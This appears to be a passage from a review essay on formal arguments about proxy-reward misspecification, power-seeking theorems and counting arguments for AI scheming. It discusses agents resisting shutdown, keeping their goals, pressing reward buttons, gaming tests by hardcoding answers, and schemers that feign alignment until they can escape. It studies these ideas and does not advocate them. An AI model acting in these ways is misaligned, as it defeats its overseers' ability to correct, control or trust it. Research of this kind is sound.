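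Karwowski and colleagues work in Markov decision processes with finitely many states and actions. They represent each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, much as Turner and colleagues used visit distributions. The available policies form a solid shape with flat faces. A reward function is a direction in the same space, and policies further along that direction are better. The error in a proxy is the angle between its direction and the true reward's direction.

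To illustrate the result, suppose a walker in a field should go north-west but has been told to go as far north as possible, an error of 45 degrees. Each step north also takes the walker 0.71 of a step north-west. Eventually the walker meets a wall running 60 degrees east of north. The only way to get further north is to follow the wall, and each step along it gains half a step of north but loses about a quarter of a step of north-west. Training behaves similarly when it reaches a face of the shape that bounds what is possible. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is below 90 degrees and training starts inside the shape, the true reward is certain to rise at first. After that, each new face may turn training in a direction that lowers the true reward.

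This model has no omitted attribute, and the possible loss is limited because a finite world with discounting has a worst policy. Harm is also less common than in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, where every incomplete proxy eventually does harm once the conditions hold. Karwowski and colleagues tested 30,400 combinations of small worlds, rewards and proxies, and the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of them.

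The geometry also gives a rule for when to stop training. If the proxy is scaled so that a unit step in its own direction gains 1, and the error is at most θ, training is safe as long as each unit step gains at least sin θ of the proxy. With an error of up to 45 degrees, the walker should stop when a unit step takes it less than 0.71 units north. A step along the wall takes it only 0.5 units north, so the walker stops on reaching the wall.

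Stopping can mean missing out on reward. The true direction might have been north-east, which is also 45 degrees from north, and then each step along the wall would have gained 0.97. In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall in true reward, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the kind and size of world. The rule also requires a reliable upper limit on the error. If the real angle is larger than that limit, the result can be as bad as with no rule.

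### Random errors and limited optimization

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, relaxed the assumption of unlimited optimization. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a reward model to predict people's judgments and then train a language model to score well on it. Developers usually add a penalty based on the *KL divergence*, which measures how much the trained model's output probabilities differ from the original model's.

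The proxy reward here is true utility plus an error. The outcome depends on how often the error is extremely large. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve, and *light-tailed* otherwise. Suppose a model behaves as before, except that a share 10/*t* of its outputs have errors above some high level *t*. This adds about 10 or more to its average reward. The table gives the KL divergence when the original probability of an error above *t* was 1/*t*³ (heavy-tailed) or e^(−*t*) (light-tailed).

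| *t* | Share of outputs with errors above *t* | Divergence, heavy tail | Divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

Kwa and colleagues prove that, for any heavy-tailed reward with a finite average, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while diverging arbitrarily little from the original model. If the heavy tail comes from errors in the reward and utility is light-tailed, those policies are no more useful than the original model. They call this result catastrophic Goodhart, though it means only that the model fails to improve.

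They also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of utility, and utility has no upper limit, then utility grows without limit as the penalty weakens. Some imperfect proxies are therefore safe to optimize very hard.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model does not meet the independence condition. In the logarithmic example, the proxy exceeds true utility by −ln *z*, so the error grows because the robot takes away something the human values. Kwa and colleagues cite the model as one reason extreme optimization can reduce utility. They also think that errors in real reward models are probably not independent of utility, and they show that weaker conditions are not always enough. For instance, if only mediocre outputs receive random errors, the highest scores go to mediocre outputs with large positive errors, even though the errors average zero at every level of quality.

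Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for inputs with exceptionally high rewards. A language model that produced the best of these 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in average reward, at a divergence of about 13. Heavy-tailed errors therefore did not seem to be a problem for these reward models, but the researchers could not search all possible inputs, and they warn that future rewards may differ.

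### Rewarding the means as well as the end

A proxy can also be harmful without a common budget. In Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, the proxy omits nothing, and its only fault is to give some reward for progress towards the goal. Their world has three states, which an agent visits in a cycle:

| State | True reward per step | What happens next |
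|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | The agent can wait for a chance to move on, which comes with a small probability ε at each step |
| Stepping stone | −1 | The agent can stay or move to the goal |
| Goal | *M*, a large number | The agent returns to the common state |

Suppose *M* is 100 and ε is 0.01, so the wait lasts 100 steps on average. An agent that keeps cycling earns 99 every 102 steps, or 0.97 per step. Suppose the proxy instead gives 5 for being at the stepping stone, rather than −1. Cycling then earns 105 in proxy reward every 102 steps, or 1.03 per step, while staying at the stepping stone earns 5 per step. The best policy for the proxy is to stay there forever, which gives the human −1 per step, the worst average possible in this world.

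A much smaller error would also make the agent stay, since it does so whenever the proxy gives the stepping stone more than about 0.99. Marklund and colleagues measure the error by how much of a state's *value* is mixed with the true reward. A state's value reflects the reward the human can expect to follow from it. In this example, a proxy made of 97% true reward and 3% value produces the worst outcome. They prove that any fixed degree of mixing, however slight, does the same if *M* is large enough and ε small enough.

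Such mixing can arise when a system learns its reward from people's choices. A person may choose vegetables over ice cream for their health, and the system may infer that they like the taste. Marklund and colleagues show that a standard method of learning from people's choices can mistake value for reward if people judge short stretches of behavior partly by what they expect to follow. In the three-state world, the agent then settles at the stepping stone.

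The theorem covers only this world, and Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of mixing is probably too strict to hold exactly in real settings. They expect the problem wherever an agent can rarely return to high-reward states but can easily return to the unrewarding states that lead to them. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, other researchers trained an agent on a learned reward, and it climbed to the top rung of a ladder on the way to the key and stayed there. A hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder might keep a patient practicing one-minute delays in handwashing and never move on to longer ones, because it would get no further reward once the patient was cured.

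Marklund and colleagues also describe a way an agent could come to resist shutdown that differs from the one in Turner and colleagues' theorem. Suppose people want an agent to shut itself down, and its learned reward gives some credit for steps towards doing so. The agent may then stay on to keep taking those steps.

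## Whether counting reward functions assumes the conclusion

Skeptics often complain that the conclusions of the power-seeking theorems are already contained in their assumptions. Crawford made an early version of this charge in July 2023, writing that Turner and colleagues had shown only that an agent heading for a larger part of the state space is more likely to optimize a random reward function. On this reading, the theorem is a count of outcomes, and more of the possible goals require staying switched on because more of the outcomes do.

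His summary is fair for the result about end states, which applies to agents of unlimited patience, but it can fail for agents that discount the future. Suppose a robot can settle in a room one step away or in any of ten rooms five steps away, with no reward on the way, and all eleven rooms have random rewards between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.5, a reward in a distant room is worth a sixteenth of the same reward in the near one, so the robot chooses a distant room for only about 6% of goals. Turner and colleagues' theorem about forks does not apply here because the near and distant plans differ in timing.

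The theorem has conditions that can fail, and it is circular only in the sense that every proof's conclusion is contained in its premises. The dispute is about whether its premises hold for AI systems: goals are rewards attached to states, the modeller has divided the world into states correctly, swapped goals deserve equal weight, and having more options is the kind of power people fear.

### Goals about results and goals about conduct

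If rewards attach to states, POWER depends on what a state records. In *MDPs are not subjective*, Turner quotes a critic who imagined a student writing up every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the blog is part of the state, different histories never lead to the same state. The possible futures then form a tree that branches at the same rate everywhere, and with independent random rewards every state has the same POWER.

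In a smaller example, a robot chooses between a left and a right button twice. Pressing left first takes it to Paris, whatever it presses next, while pressing right first lets it choose between Rome and Vienna. If the state is just the robot's final city, 4 of the 6 ways to rank the cities favor pressing right first. If the state also includes a log of the buttons pressed, Paris becomes two end states, one for each second press, and the 24 possible rankings split evenly between left and right. Adding the log removes the tendency to favor right, even though the log affects nothing else.

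In online discussions with this critic, Turner agreed that most goals over the enlarged states favor nothing in particular. But a goal that concerns only cities gives both versions of Paris the same value, and two thirds of such goals still favor pressing right. He thought it was easy to invent goals without instrumental aims if they could depend on everything the agent had done, but he could think of few such goals about states, apart from valuing death above everything else. The critic replied that logs are not unusual, since a security camera in the robot's room would have the same effect.

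The theorem therefore assumes that an AI's goals mostly concern results. This is plausible for an instruction such as "earn money", but less so for goals such as never lying or always asking permission, which concern the agent's own conduct.

The critic's next example was a sales chatbot whose state is all the text written so far. Customers can't stop it from writing, even by closing the browser window. Every message leads to a new state with as many possible continuations, so POWER is again the same everywhere. The critic argued that a capable enough chatbot might still try to collect vast payments by manipulating a customer into starting a process that takes over the world's computers.

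Turner answered that an agent rewarded for payments might do this but that most goals would not favor it, because nothing that happens in the world adds to or limits what the chatbot can write. If someone could switch the chatbot off, the model would have to include that, and POWER would vary again. His answer is right about most goals. But a chatbot that maximizes payments could be dangerous even if nearly all other goals were harmless in its position, and a count of all goals would not reveal that.

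### Streets, vases and unpredictable ghosts

The critic also looked for worlds in which most goals favor giving up POWER. One example is a one-way street with five parking places, the last of which is shutdown. At each place the car can stay forever or drive on. The values in the table are for a very patient agent and independent random rewards between 0 and 1. The last column counts only the places the car can still reach.

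| Parking place | Places within reach | POWER | Share of goals that favor driving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.83 | 80% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.80 | 75% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.75 | 67% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.67 | 50% |
| 5 (shutdown) | 1 | 0.50 | – |

Staying put preserves the most options, but at the first three places driving on is better for most goals. The same is true when an agent can wait in a hallway whose doors lock once it goes through them. The hallway has the most POWER because the agent can still reach every room, but most goals require leaving it.

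Turner replied that the street does not meet the theorem's condition that the two sets of end states must not overlap, because a car that waits at the first place can still reach all the later ones. The theorem does imply that most goals lead the car to stop before the last place, and four fifths of them do. He conceded that the paper should have explained the condition better. He had concentrated on survival because it meets the condition automatically, since a dead agent can do nothing that a living one does.

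Another dispute concerned whether an agent would break a vase. Turner and colleagues suggest that optimal policies tend to avoid breaking one, because an agent has fewer options afterwards. The critic pointed out that swapping "intact" and "broken" turns every goal that favors a whole vase into one that favors a broken vase. Turner then clarified that most agents will not break the vase immediately, though they may later. These two points are compatible for a very patient agent, because it can wait to break the vase if it wants it broken, but has to leave it alone now if it wants it whole.

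Randomness can also prevent the theorem from applying. In a version of Pac-Man where one ghost moves at random, being caught now guarantees one particular final screen. After an escape, no plan guarantees any particular final screen, because the random ghost could be anywhere. The options after escaping therefore do not contain an exact copy of being caught, so the theorem no longer implies that most goals favor escape.

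Defenders can say that a good theorem states its conditions explicitly, as this one does with symmetry, so that anyone with a model of the environment can check them. Turner said he could nearly always use his theorems to reason about new environments he thought of, apart from known problems such as agents that cannot see everything. But nobody has a complete model of the environment in which an advanced AI would act. The critic concluded that people should not cite the paper as a formal proof of a core argument about AI risk. Turner agreed, though he thought the paper's caveats had already made this clear.

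### How many states make up a shutdown

Even people who agree about the environment must decide which outcomes count as different. Turner's critics argued that what looks like one final state might equally be a million states that look alike to us, in which case most goals would favor going there. Turner once accepted this argument but later rejected it. In *MDPs are not subjective* he argues that the agent's design and the workings of its task determine which states are distinct. If a program receives Pac-Man's screens as input, each distinct screen is a state. The claim that one ghost stands for an astronomical number of final states is false, and anyone can check it. If it were true, he adds, optimal policies would tend to make Pac-Man die immediately.

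Another commenter replied that engineers still choose the design. A very crude program might distinguish only three states: the start, being caught, and living happily ever after. Being caught would then be best for as many goals as living happily ever after. Turner accepted that many designs are possible. He argued that one should first predict which of them engineers will use, and that the count then involves no subjective choice. He found it plausible that the choice of design would make little difference in practice but did not claim to have shown it.

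In 2026 Thorstad used the same issue to construct a dilemma. He takes Turner and colleagues' eight-state world, in which an agent can go left, go right or shut down, and replaces the shutdown state with a large network called Dreamland. An agent in Dreamland can move between any two of its states in one step but can never leave. Each state represents a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, its options contain a copy of the options on either side. Turner and colleagues' theorem then implies that most reward functions favor going there, at every discount rate.

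For example, suppose a patient agent can choose among nine harmless end states and three others, all with different rewards. In 75% of the possible arrangements of those rewards, a harmless state has the highest reward, so the agent chooses it.

Turner and colleagues could accept this result, but Thorstad argues that the threat would then not be durable, because engineers could remove it by teaching AIs about Dreamland. Turner and colleagues could instead reply that a sophisticated agent would see through the trick and value all nine states about equally. The nine would then count as one, and Dreamland would hold the best reward in only 1 case out of 4. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this response, but it gives up the method of counting states. If nine states can count as one, we can infer little about whether an agent will avoid shutdown from the fact that a model represents it as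 a single state.

Turner's remark about the ghost in effect accepts the first option. But Dreamland would be harder to build than Thorstad suggests. Engineers would need an agent whose goals distinguish one kind of sheep-counting from another. They would also need 297 harmless states for 99% of the arrangements to favor those states over just three alternatives.

A defender who prefers the second option can still argue that most goals distinguish more finely among events in the outside world than among the states of a switched-off machine. This seems likely, since nearly everything people want from an AI happens outside it, but it is a claim about what AIs will care about, and counting states does not support it.

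### The weight of a swapped goal

Thorstad's other argument is that swapped values have no influence on the agent, which Thorstad calls the *motivational inertness* of swaps. In the original eight-state world, suppose an agent values shutdown at 3, each room on the left at 2, each room on the right at 1 and everything else at 0. It will shut down. It would go right instead if shutdown and a room on the right traded values, but it acts on the values it has.

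The swaps would still matter if the agent could easily have ended up with different values. Thorstad doubts that the possibility of swapping values shows this. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and he does not think he could easily have had these values the other way round. Adding more crimes makes no difference. If he values blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500, there are 24 ways to assign the four numbers to the four acts, and a crime gets the highest value in 18 of them, but this hardly suggests that he had a three-in-four chance of preferring crime.

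This reading of the mathematics is hard to dispute. *The Veto Variable* (2026) relies on the theorems to argue that power-seeking is more than a hypothesis, but also notes that they describe tendencies across many goals, not facts about any fixed agent. The analogy is weaker as an argument about AI. It works because ordinary upbringing is quite good at producing people who do not rob old ladies. Whether training does as well for AIs is an empirical question. Krakovna and Kramár's version of the theorem also partly avoids the objection, since it swaps rewards only between states that the agent never visited in training.

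Defenders do not need to assume that all goals are equally likely, because the theorem requires only that swapped versions of a goal have the same weight. The rewards can be uniform or skewed, and the reward in one state can be related to the reward in another.

The conclusion can also hold when the weights are somewhat unequal. In the earlier example of a corridor leading to three end states, 6 of the 24 arrangements favored shutdown. If designers made each of those 6 three times as likely as each of the others, the odds of shutdown would be even. If they made them ten times as likely, the agent would avoid shutdown only 23% of the time. With 99 other end states, designers would have to make shutdown-favoring goals 99 times as likely to reach even odds. On this reading, the count measures how strongly the process that produces goals must favor shutdown to overcome the default.

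Turner's critic proposed weighting goals by how likely people are to meet an AI that pursues them, with simpler goals counting for more. Turner answered that the formula for POWER accepts any distribution over goals, including that one. But the swapping argument doesn't guarantee its result for that distribution, because a swap can turn a simple goal into a complicated one. Anyone who thinks a superintelligence is *likely* to seek power needs some distribution over its possible goals. Gallow, who had assumed random desires in his own work, asked people who object to that assumption which distribution they would use instead.

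### Gallow's randomly chosen desires

Gallow approached the question through decision theory instead of reward functions on states. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and assigns a number to every way the world could turn out, according to how well it satisfies Sia's desires. He calls the desires random if they meet three conditions:

- We expect every possible world to satisfy Sia equally well.
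- Each world is as likely to exceed that expectation by a given amount as to fall short by the same amount.
- Learning how Sia values some worlds tells us nothing about the others.

Gallow also assumes that a description of a world includes what Sia did, as the log of buttons does. Turner and colleagues, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares before them, instead allowed different acts to lead to the same outcome. Gallow thinks his assumption suits the real world better, since a Sia that loves calculating π, for instance, might not want to stop to rearrange humanity's atoms.

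Under these conditions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of two acts, however different their consequences. With three or more acts, Sia chooses any given one of the *n* acts with a probability of at least 1/2^(*n*−1), or 25% when there are three. But the probabilities need not be equal, and Gallow found three biases.

Sia tends to choose acts that leave less to chance, at least if the values it assigns to worlds are drawn at random from a bell curve. The value of an act with only one possible result is the value of a single world, which may be very high or very low. The value of an act with ten equally likely results is an average of ten random numbers, which is usually close to the middle. The spread of an act's possible values is proportional to the square root of the sum of its squared probabilities, which is 1 for the certain act and 0.32 for the gamble. If Sia must choose between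 one certain act and two such gambles, it takes the certain act about 43% of the time and each gamble about 28%. This bias need not favor survival, since in Pac-Man with a ghost that moves at random, being caught is the option that leaves the least to chance.

Sia also tends to choose acts that allow more choices later. Suppose there are ten prizes, and each day Sia can take that day's prize or wait for the next. Each prize is equally likely to be its favorite, so Sia has a 90% chance of waiting on the first day. This bias persists whether Sia commits to a whole plan in advance or predicts what it will want at each stage. It also addresses a worry about Gallow's first result, because any two complete plans can be equally attractive on average even though most plans begin the same way.

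The last bias is towards Sia keeping its present desires. Suppose Sia can either keep them and then choose between A and B, or change them in a way that will make it choose A. It compares one world in which its desires have changed with the better of two in which they have not. If the values of all three worlds come from the same distribution, Sia keeps its desires two times out of three. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (*Philosophical Studies*) disputes the stronger claim that instrumental rationality *requires* an agent to preserve its goals.

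Gallow's second bias, toward plans with more later choices, is close to Turner and colleagues' result, but he doubts that it amounts to seeking power or even survival. In one of his examples, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Most of the available plans begin with roulette, so a Sia equally likely to choose any plan will probably play. Here the second bias conflicts with the first, which is against leaving things to chance, because plans with more later choices often leave more to chance. Asked about such conflicts, Gallow said he did not know which bias would be stronger.

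He also questions whether getting rid of people would increase Sia's options, since other thinking agents tend to force more decisions on it. More options are also not always worth having, because choosing takes effort and an agent with more options than its neighbors may provoke resentment.

Gallow concludes that the three biases at best weakly support Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome of creating superintelligence. A bias can make an outcome more likely without making it likely. For example, a person asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to say either. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say that the exact force of convergence arguments is still under investigation, citing Gallow's results.

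### Tarsney's kinds of power

Tarsney thought the idea that power is useful for most goals was partly right, and he tried to state it with fewer assumptions. He dropped Gallow's requirement that the values of different outcomes be independent. He assumed instead that swapping the values of outcomes never changes a utility function's probability, that every region of possible utility functions has positive probability, and that the agent almost surely cares about something. In his model, the agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events and maximizes expected utility over the final outcomes.

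He measures power by the *lotteries*, or probability distributions over outcomes, that an agent can bring about from a given position. One position can offer a wider range of lotteries than another in several senses:

| The stronger position's lotteries | Chance that a random agent prefers the stronger position |
|---|---|
| Include all of the weaker position's lotteries and some others | More than half |
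| Extend beyond the weaker position's lotteries in every direction | Practically certain |
| Include a relabelled copy of the weaker position's lotteries and some others | At least half |
| Extend beyond a relabelled copy in every direction | More than half |

Money or computing power might extend an agent's lotteries in every direction by making it more likely to succeed at whatever it tries. The third row is closest to Turner and colleagues' theorem, and in that case extra options may not make an agent more likely to choose the side that has them. Suppose going up gives outcomes X, Y and Z probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice between probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and probabilities of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The first of these is the up option with X and Y swapped, and the second is an extra option. The agent still goes up if it prefers X to Y and down if it prefers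 Y to X, and those two preferences are equally likely.

Gallow objected that some definitions of power make its usefulness trivial. If power means being able to pursue one's ends at no cost, he wrote, it is useful in the same sense that cost-free birthday candles are. Tarsney admits that his first two results are elementary but says they are tautologies only in the sense that all of mathematics might be. The results also imply that an agent that values a stronger position may accept some cost or risk to reach it.

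The results also cover several items on Bostrom's list. A dead agent has only one lottery available, which a living agent can usually get by doing nothing. An agent that gains free information can always ignore it, so learning removes none of its options.

In real choices, though, gaining one option usually means losing another, and then there may be no measure of power that predicts what a random agent will do. Suppose there are four outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. In another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. The table gives the agent's expected utility if good outcomes are worth 1 and bad ones 0.

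| | One bad outcome, three good | One good outcome, three bad |
|---|---|---|
| Rule out one outcome | 1 | 0.33 |
| Favor one outcome | 0.83 | 0.50 |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection from the worst outcome, while one that is hard to please wants help reaching the best. Tarsney uses this example to prove that, under his assumptions, no ranking of all positions by power can predict the choices of random agents, so predicting them requires knowing something about how the agents got their goals.

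The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for any agent that maximizes expected utility, and coming close to absolute power is nearly as good. Tarsney's results are therefore most informative about AIs with a good chance of near-total control. They are much less informative about AIs in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people cannot come close to such control and trying to gain power is risky.

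Even absolute power in this sense need not come at anyone else's expense. In Tarsney's example, friends ordering a pizza together are so deferential that they would all accept whatever toppings any one of them suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Thorstad similarly points out that an agent may seek POWER to benefit humanity, save the whales or drink green tea. Tarsney expects power to be at least partly a contest when agents want different things and will not defer to one another, but he leaves the conditions for future work.

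He also does not argue that the goals of real AIs will be anything like random. He adds that if they were, the exact odds would hardly matter, since even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about.

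## Whether training produces the agents the theorems describe

The theorems treat a reward function as the agent's goal, but in practice a reward is a number that a program uses to adjust a neural network during training, and the trained network may not act to maximize it. Turner came to think that his first paper on power-seeking had badly confused the two. He also came to doubt that counting goals or functions reveals much about what training will produce.

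### What reward does in training

A neural network's *parameters* are the numbers that determine how it responds to each input. In common training methods called *policy gradients*, the network gives each available action a probability, the training program picks an action at random according to those probabilities, and the environment returns a reward. The program then changes the parameters to make rewarded actions more likely in similar situations.

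Suppose a robot can put trash in a bin, wander about, or press the button its trainer uses to deliver rewards. Each action has a score, and the robot chooses an action with probability proportional to e^score. After a reward, the program raises the chosen action's score by the reward times (1 − the action's probability) and lowers each other action's score by the reward times its own probability. The table shows what happens when the robot puts trash in the bin once.

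| Action | Reward if taken | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put trash in the bin | 1 | 49.5% | 72.5% |
| Wander about | 0 | 49.5% | 26.7% |
| Press the button | 10 | 1.0% | 0.9% |

The optimal policy is to press the button at every step, but what the robot learns depends on what it tries. Because it has never pressed the button, the update makes pressing slightly less likely. If it had happened to press the button first, the same rule would have raised the probability of pressing it again to over 99.99%.

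In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argued that networks trained with rewards will not mainly value reward. He called a system a *reward optimizer* if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. When a robot earns a reward for putting trash away, its network is probably processing information about trash, so the update strengthens that processing. If the network has never had thoughts about reward, the update cannot strengthen them. He advised trainers to keep any button that triggers reward out of the AI's reach until it can understand what pressing the button would do.

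Textbooks contain proofs that some algorithms converge to the optimal policy, which seems to contradict Turner. One such algorithm keeps a table of every state and repeatedly passes the value of each state back to its neighbors. If taking a drug on the far side of the world would be hugely rewarding, that value eventually reaches the agent's present location, and the agent goes there. Turner replied that the conditions of these proofs fail in the real world, where an AI that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

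He also rejected the argument that training must produce reward optimizers because it selects for high reward. Evolution selected for passing on genes, yet it produced people who care about many other things. Training that selects for high reward also selects for whatever accompanies it. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects for reaching red objects as strongly as for earning reward.

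Turner's case relies partly on instrumental convergence. A clever robot that wants trash put away could foresee that pressing its reward button would turn it into a robot that wants to press buttons. It would leave the button alone for the same reason Omohundro's agents protect their goals. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, remarked that the robot would probably still want control of the button so that no one could change its values. An agent that doesn't care about reward can still have a reason to seek power.

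The essay concerns policy gradients, and other methods may differ. Turner agrees that AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, would maximize reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports an objection by the writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Turner suspects the answer depends on how much of an agent's computation consists of searching through possible plans as it runs.

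Turner has also withdrawn one of his arguments. In 2022 he thought an agent could not learn to pursue reward early in training because it would not yet know what reward was. Language models already know what reward is because they have read about it before reinforcement learning begins. In a follow-up, he says that both this and the chance that models will imitate stereotypes of reward-hungry AIs make reward optimization more likely than he had thought. He still predicts that it will not arise spontaneously. He considers most of what people call reward hacking to be specification gaming, such as writing the expected test answers into a program, and his 2022 essay did not rule that out.

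### How Turner changed his mind

Richard Ngo's 2022 paper used Turner's theorem as a formal statement of instrumental convergence, but he had earlier told Turner that it was misguided to think about optimal policies at all. He suggested that the optimal policy for a human would be the arrangement of neurons best suited to reproducing. A person with that arrangement would probably be born knowing an enormous amount, and we could learn nothing from them about how people actually behave.

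Turner compared his theorem to a physicist's model of a cow as a sphere, which one can correct step by step to match real cows. Ngo thought the theorem modeled the wrong thing. In his view, an optimal policy is like a cheat sheet that lists the right answer for every situation, and it resembles skill only in very simple worlds. He knew almost nothing about the optimal policy in the video game *StarCraft*, but he could still say that AlphaStar, a program that plays the game well, would not take over the world.

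Turner had a reasonable answer to part of this, which was that if people can see that most goals are easier to achieve by staying switched on, a superintelligent agent presumably can too, even if it is far from optimal. Ngo's other objection was harder to answer. Agents pursue the goals they learned in training, which may be nothing like a random sample of reward functions. For example, neural networks might readily learn to follow rules but rarely learn to plan towards outcomes. Agents trained on almost any reward could then do well without adopting the aims that Omohundro and Bostrom listed.

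Turner later wrote that Ngo had been "very right" about optimal policies and that failing to listen had made his own work much less useful. He still thought the theorems had interesting implications for agents that plan using an internal utility function.

In a note on his second paper, which he wrote with Tadepalli, Turner said that his first paper makes the mistake about reward "super strongly". He thought the second makes it less strongly, because it discusses utility functions and learned policies, and he considered it the better paper for explaining power-seeking to other researchers. But he had hesitated to share it because he feared it would reinforce misguided worries about utility maximization. He still found the theory beautiful and thought it informative about the default incentives of agents that care about things such as diamonds or paperclips.

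Turner (2024) was harsher in a March memo, *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, in which he called himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" and cited both papers. A *counting argument* infers that a trained system will probably have some property because more of the possible goals or functions have it than lack it. He also wrote that the idea of AIs as reward maximizers had led him to misdirect thousands of hours into proving power-seeking theorems. He traced the idea partly to the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which Bostrom dismissed reinforcement learning as unpromising on the grounds that it typically creates systems that seek to maximize a reward signal. Turner called this nonsense, pointing out that reinforcement learning had since become one of the best tools for making language models do what people want.

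In the memo, Turner disputed the claim that language models will become dangerous schemers even if nobody trains them to pursue goals. He did not withdraw any proof, and he expressly declined to argue that alignment is easy. He still worried that people would build agents out of language models and give them large projects, that competition would push firms to automate decisions, that states would misuse AI, and that opaque systems and their owners would accumulate power. In September 2024 he added to his note on the second paper that he was no longer so pessimistic about technical alignment, and that most of the remaining danger he saw came from misuse.

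### What 992 addition problems show

Turner's memo drew on a draft of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope's response to a 2023 report by Carlsmith on *scheming*. A scheming AI pretends to share its developers' aims in order to gain power later. According to one argument in the report, a model that doesn't scheme needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward, while a schemer could have almost any goal, since almost any goal gives it a reason to behave well until it can escape. There would therefore be "more" schemers, and training would probably find one.

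Belrose and Pope replied that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never learn anything general. Their example is a network that other researchers trained on 992 problems to add numbers of up to four digits. There are 10,000 × 10,000, or 100 million, possible problems, and 19,999 possible sums, from 0 to 19,998. There are therefore 19,999^100,000,000, or about 10^430,100,828, functions that assign one of these sums to each problem. About 10^430,096,561 of them give the correct answer to all 992 training problems, with no restriction on their answers to the rest.

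Almost all of these functions are useless. One picked at random would get about one in 20,000 unseen problems right. Belrose and Pope found that the share of functions that get more than half right was too small for standard software to compute, but a calculation using logarithms gives roughly 1 in 10^185,000,000. Yet trained networks learn to add numbers they have never seen.

The count works much like the swapping argument in the power-seeking theorems. For an unseen problem such as 4,821 + 3,377, each function that gives the right answer has 19,998 partners that differ from it only in getting this sum wrong, and no two correct functions share a partner. So 19,998 out of every 19,999 functions that fit the training data get the sum wrong. The count is correct, but it is a very bad guide to what the network will do.

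Networks can represent the bad functions, which fit the training data but fail on new data. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed this by rewarding networks for failing on problems outside their training set. The resulting networks were nearly perfect on the training data and no better than chance on new data. Many had parameters close to those of a normally trained network that got 98.5% of new cases right. Larger networks can represent even more bad functions, yet they usually generalize better than small ones.

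The reason is *inductive bias*, the tendency of a training method to find some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. The addition example therefore shows that even if most functions that fit the training data have a property, it doesn't follow that training will probably produce that property. Krakovna and Kramár's theorem on trained agents treats all the goals that fit an agent's training as equally likely, so using it to make predictions requires a similar inference. The example does not refute the theorem itself or the claim that power would help with most goals.

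Networks usually do well on tests, but this also doesn't show that training produces good goals. Testing a network on new problems can show whether it has learned addition, but a schemer would pass ordinary tests too, because it behaves well whenever it expects to benefit. Good test results therefore do little to distinguish a schemer from an honest model.

Belrose and Pope nevertheless put the probability that scheming will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Refuting one argument for scheming cannot justify a figure that low, so they also need evidence against scheming itself. They offer some, such as a tendency of networks to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change. A schemer would have to change its behavior dramatically on noticing a subtle sign that it could escape, so this tendency is a reason to doubt scheming, though they had yet to develop the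 argument in detail.

### Uncertainty about inductive bias

Carlsmith replied that he had never relied on the strict form of the argument. He preferred a looser version, in which scheming deserves substantial weight until someone finds a reason to rule it out, because many different goals could lead a capable model to scheme and nobody knows which goals training favors. He compared this to guessing where a man ate in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. Without knowing the man's tastes, it seems reasonable to give Chinese food a high probability.

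Now suppose we learn that Bob also went golfing, although the city has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. Counting venues would have misled us about his leisure, but Carlsmith doubted that this should much change our guess about his dinner. Similarly, he thought that before anyone had tested neural networks, it would have been reasonable to worry that they would fail to generalize, and that learning they succeed doesn't show whether training favors schemers. Evidence about what training does favor would matter far more, and he was happy to set the count aside if Belrose and Pope had such evidence.

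This is a good defense of taking the possibility seriously, but it gives little support to any particular number, because the probability depends on which options you treat as equally likely. The chance that Bob ate Chinese food is 91% if he is equally likely to choose any restaurant, but one in three if he is equally likely to choose any cuisine. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, makes the same point with a puzzle by the mathematician Joseph Bertrand, which asks how likely a random chord (a straight line joining two points on a circle) is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside the circle. The answer is 1/3 if you pick the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if you pick a random point along a random radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if you pick the chord's midpoint at random within the circle.

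Unlike Belrose and Pope, the post's author still gives counting arguments some weight, but less the further they are from how developers train AI. One commenter objected that friendly goals will be rare under almost any reasonable way of counting, unless the count includes very specific information. The author replied that evolution produces legs easily, even though perhaps only a tiny fraction of the possible genomes for something at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce them, since most might just make blobs of brain. The author argued that nobody knows how hard it is to create a training process that reliably produces AIs that don't kill people.

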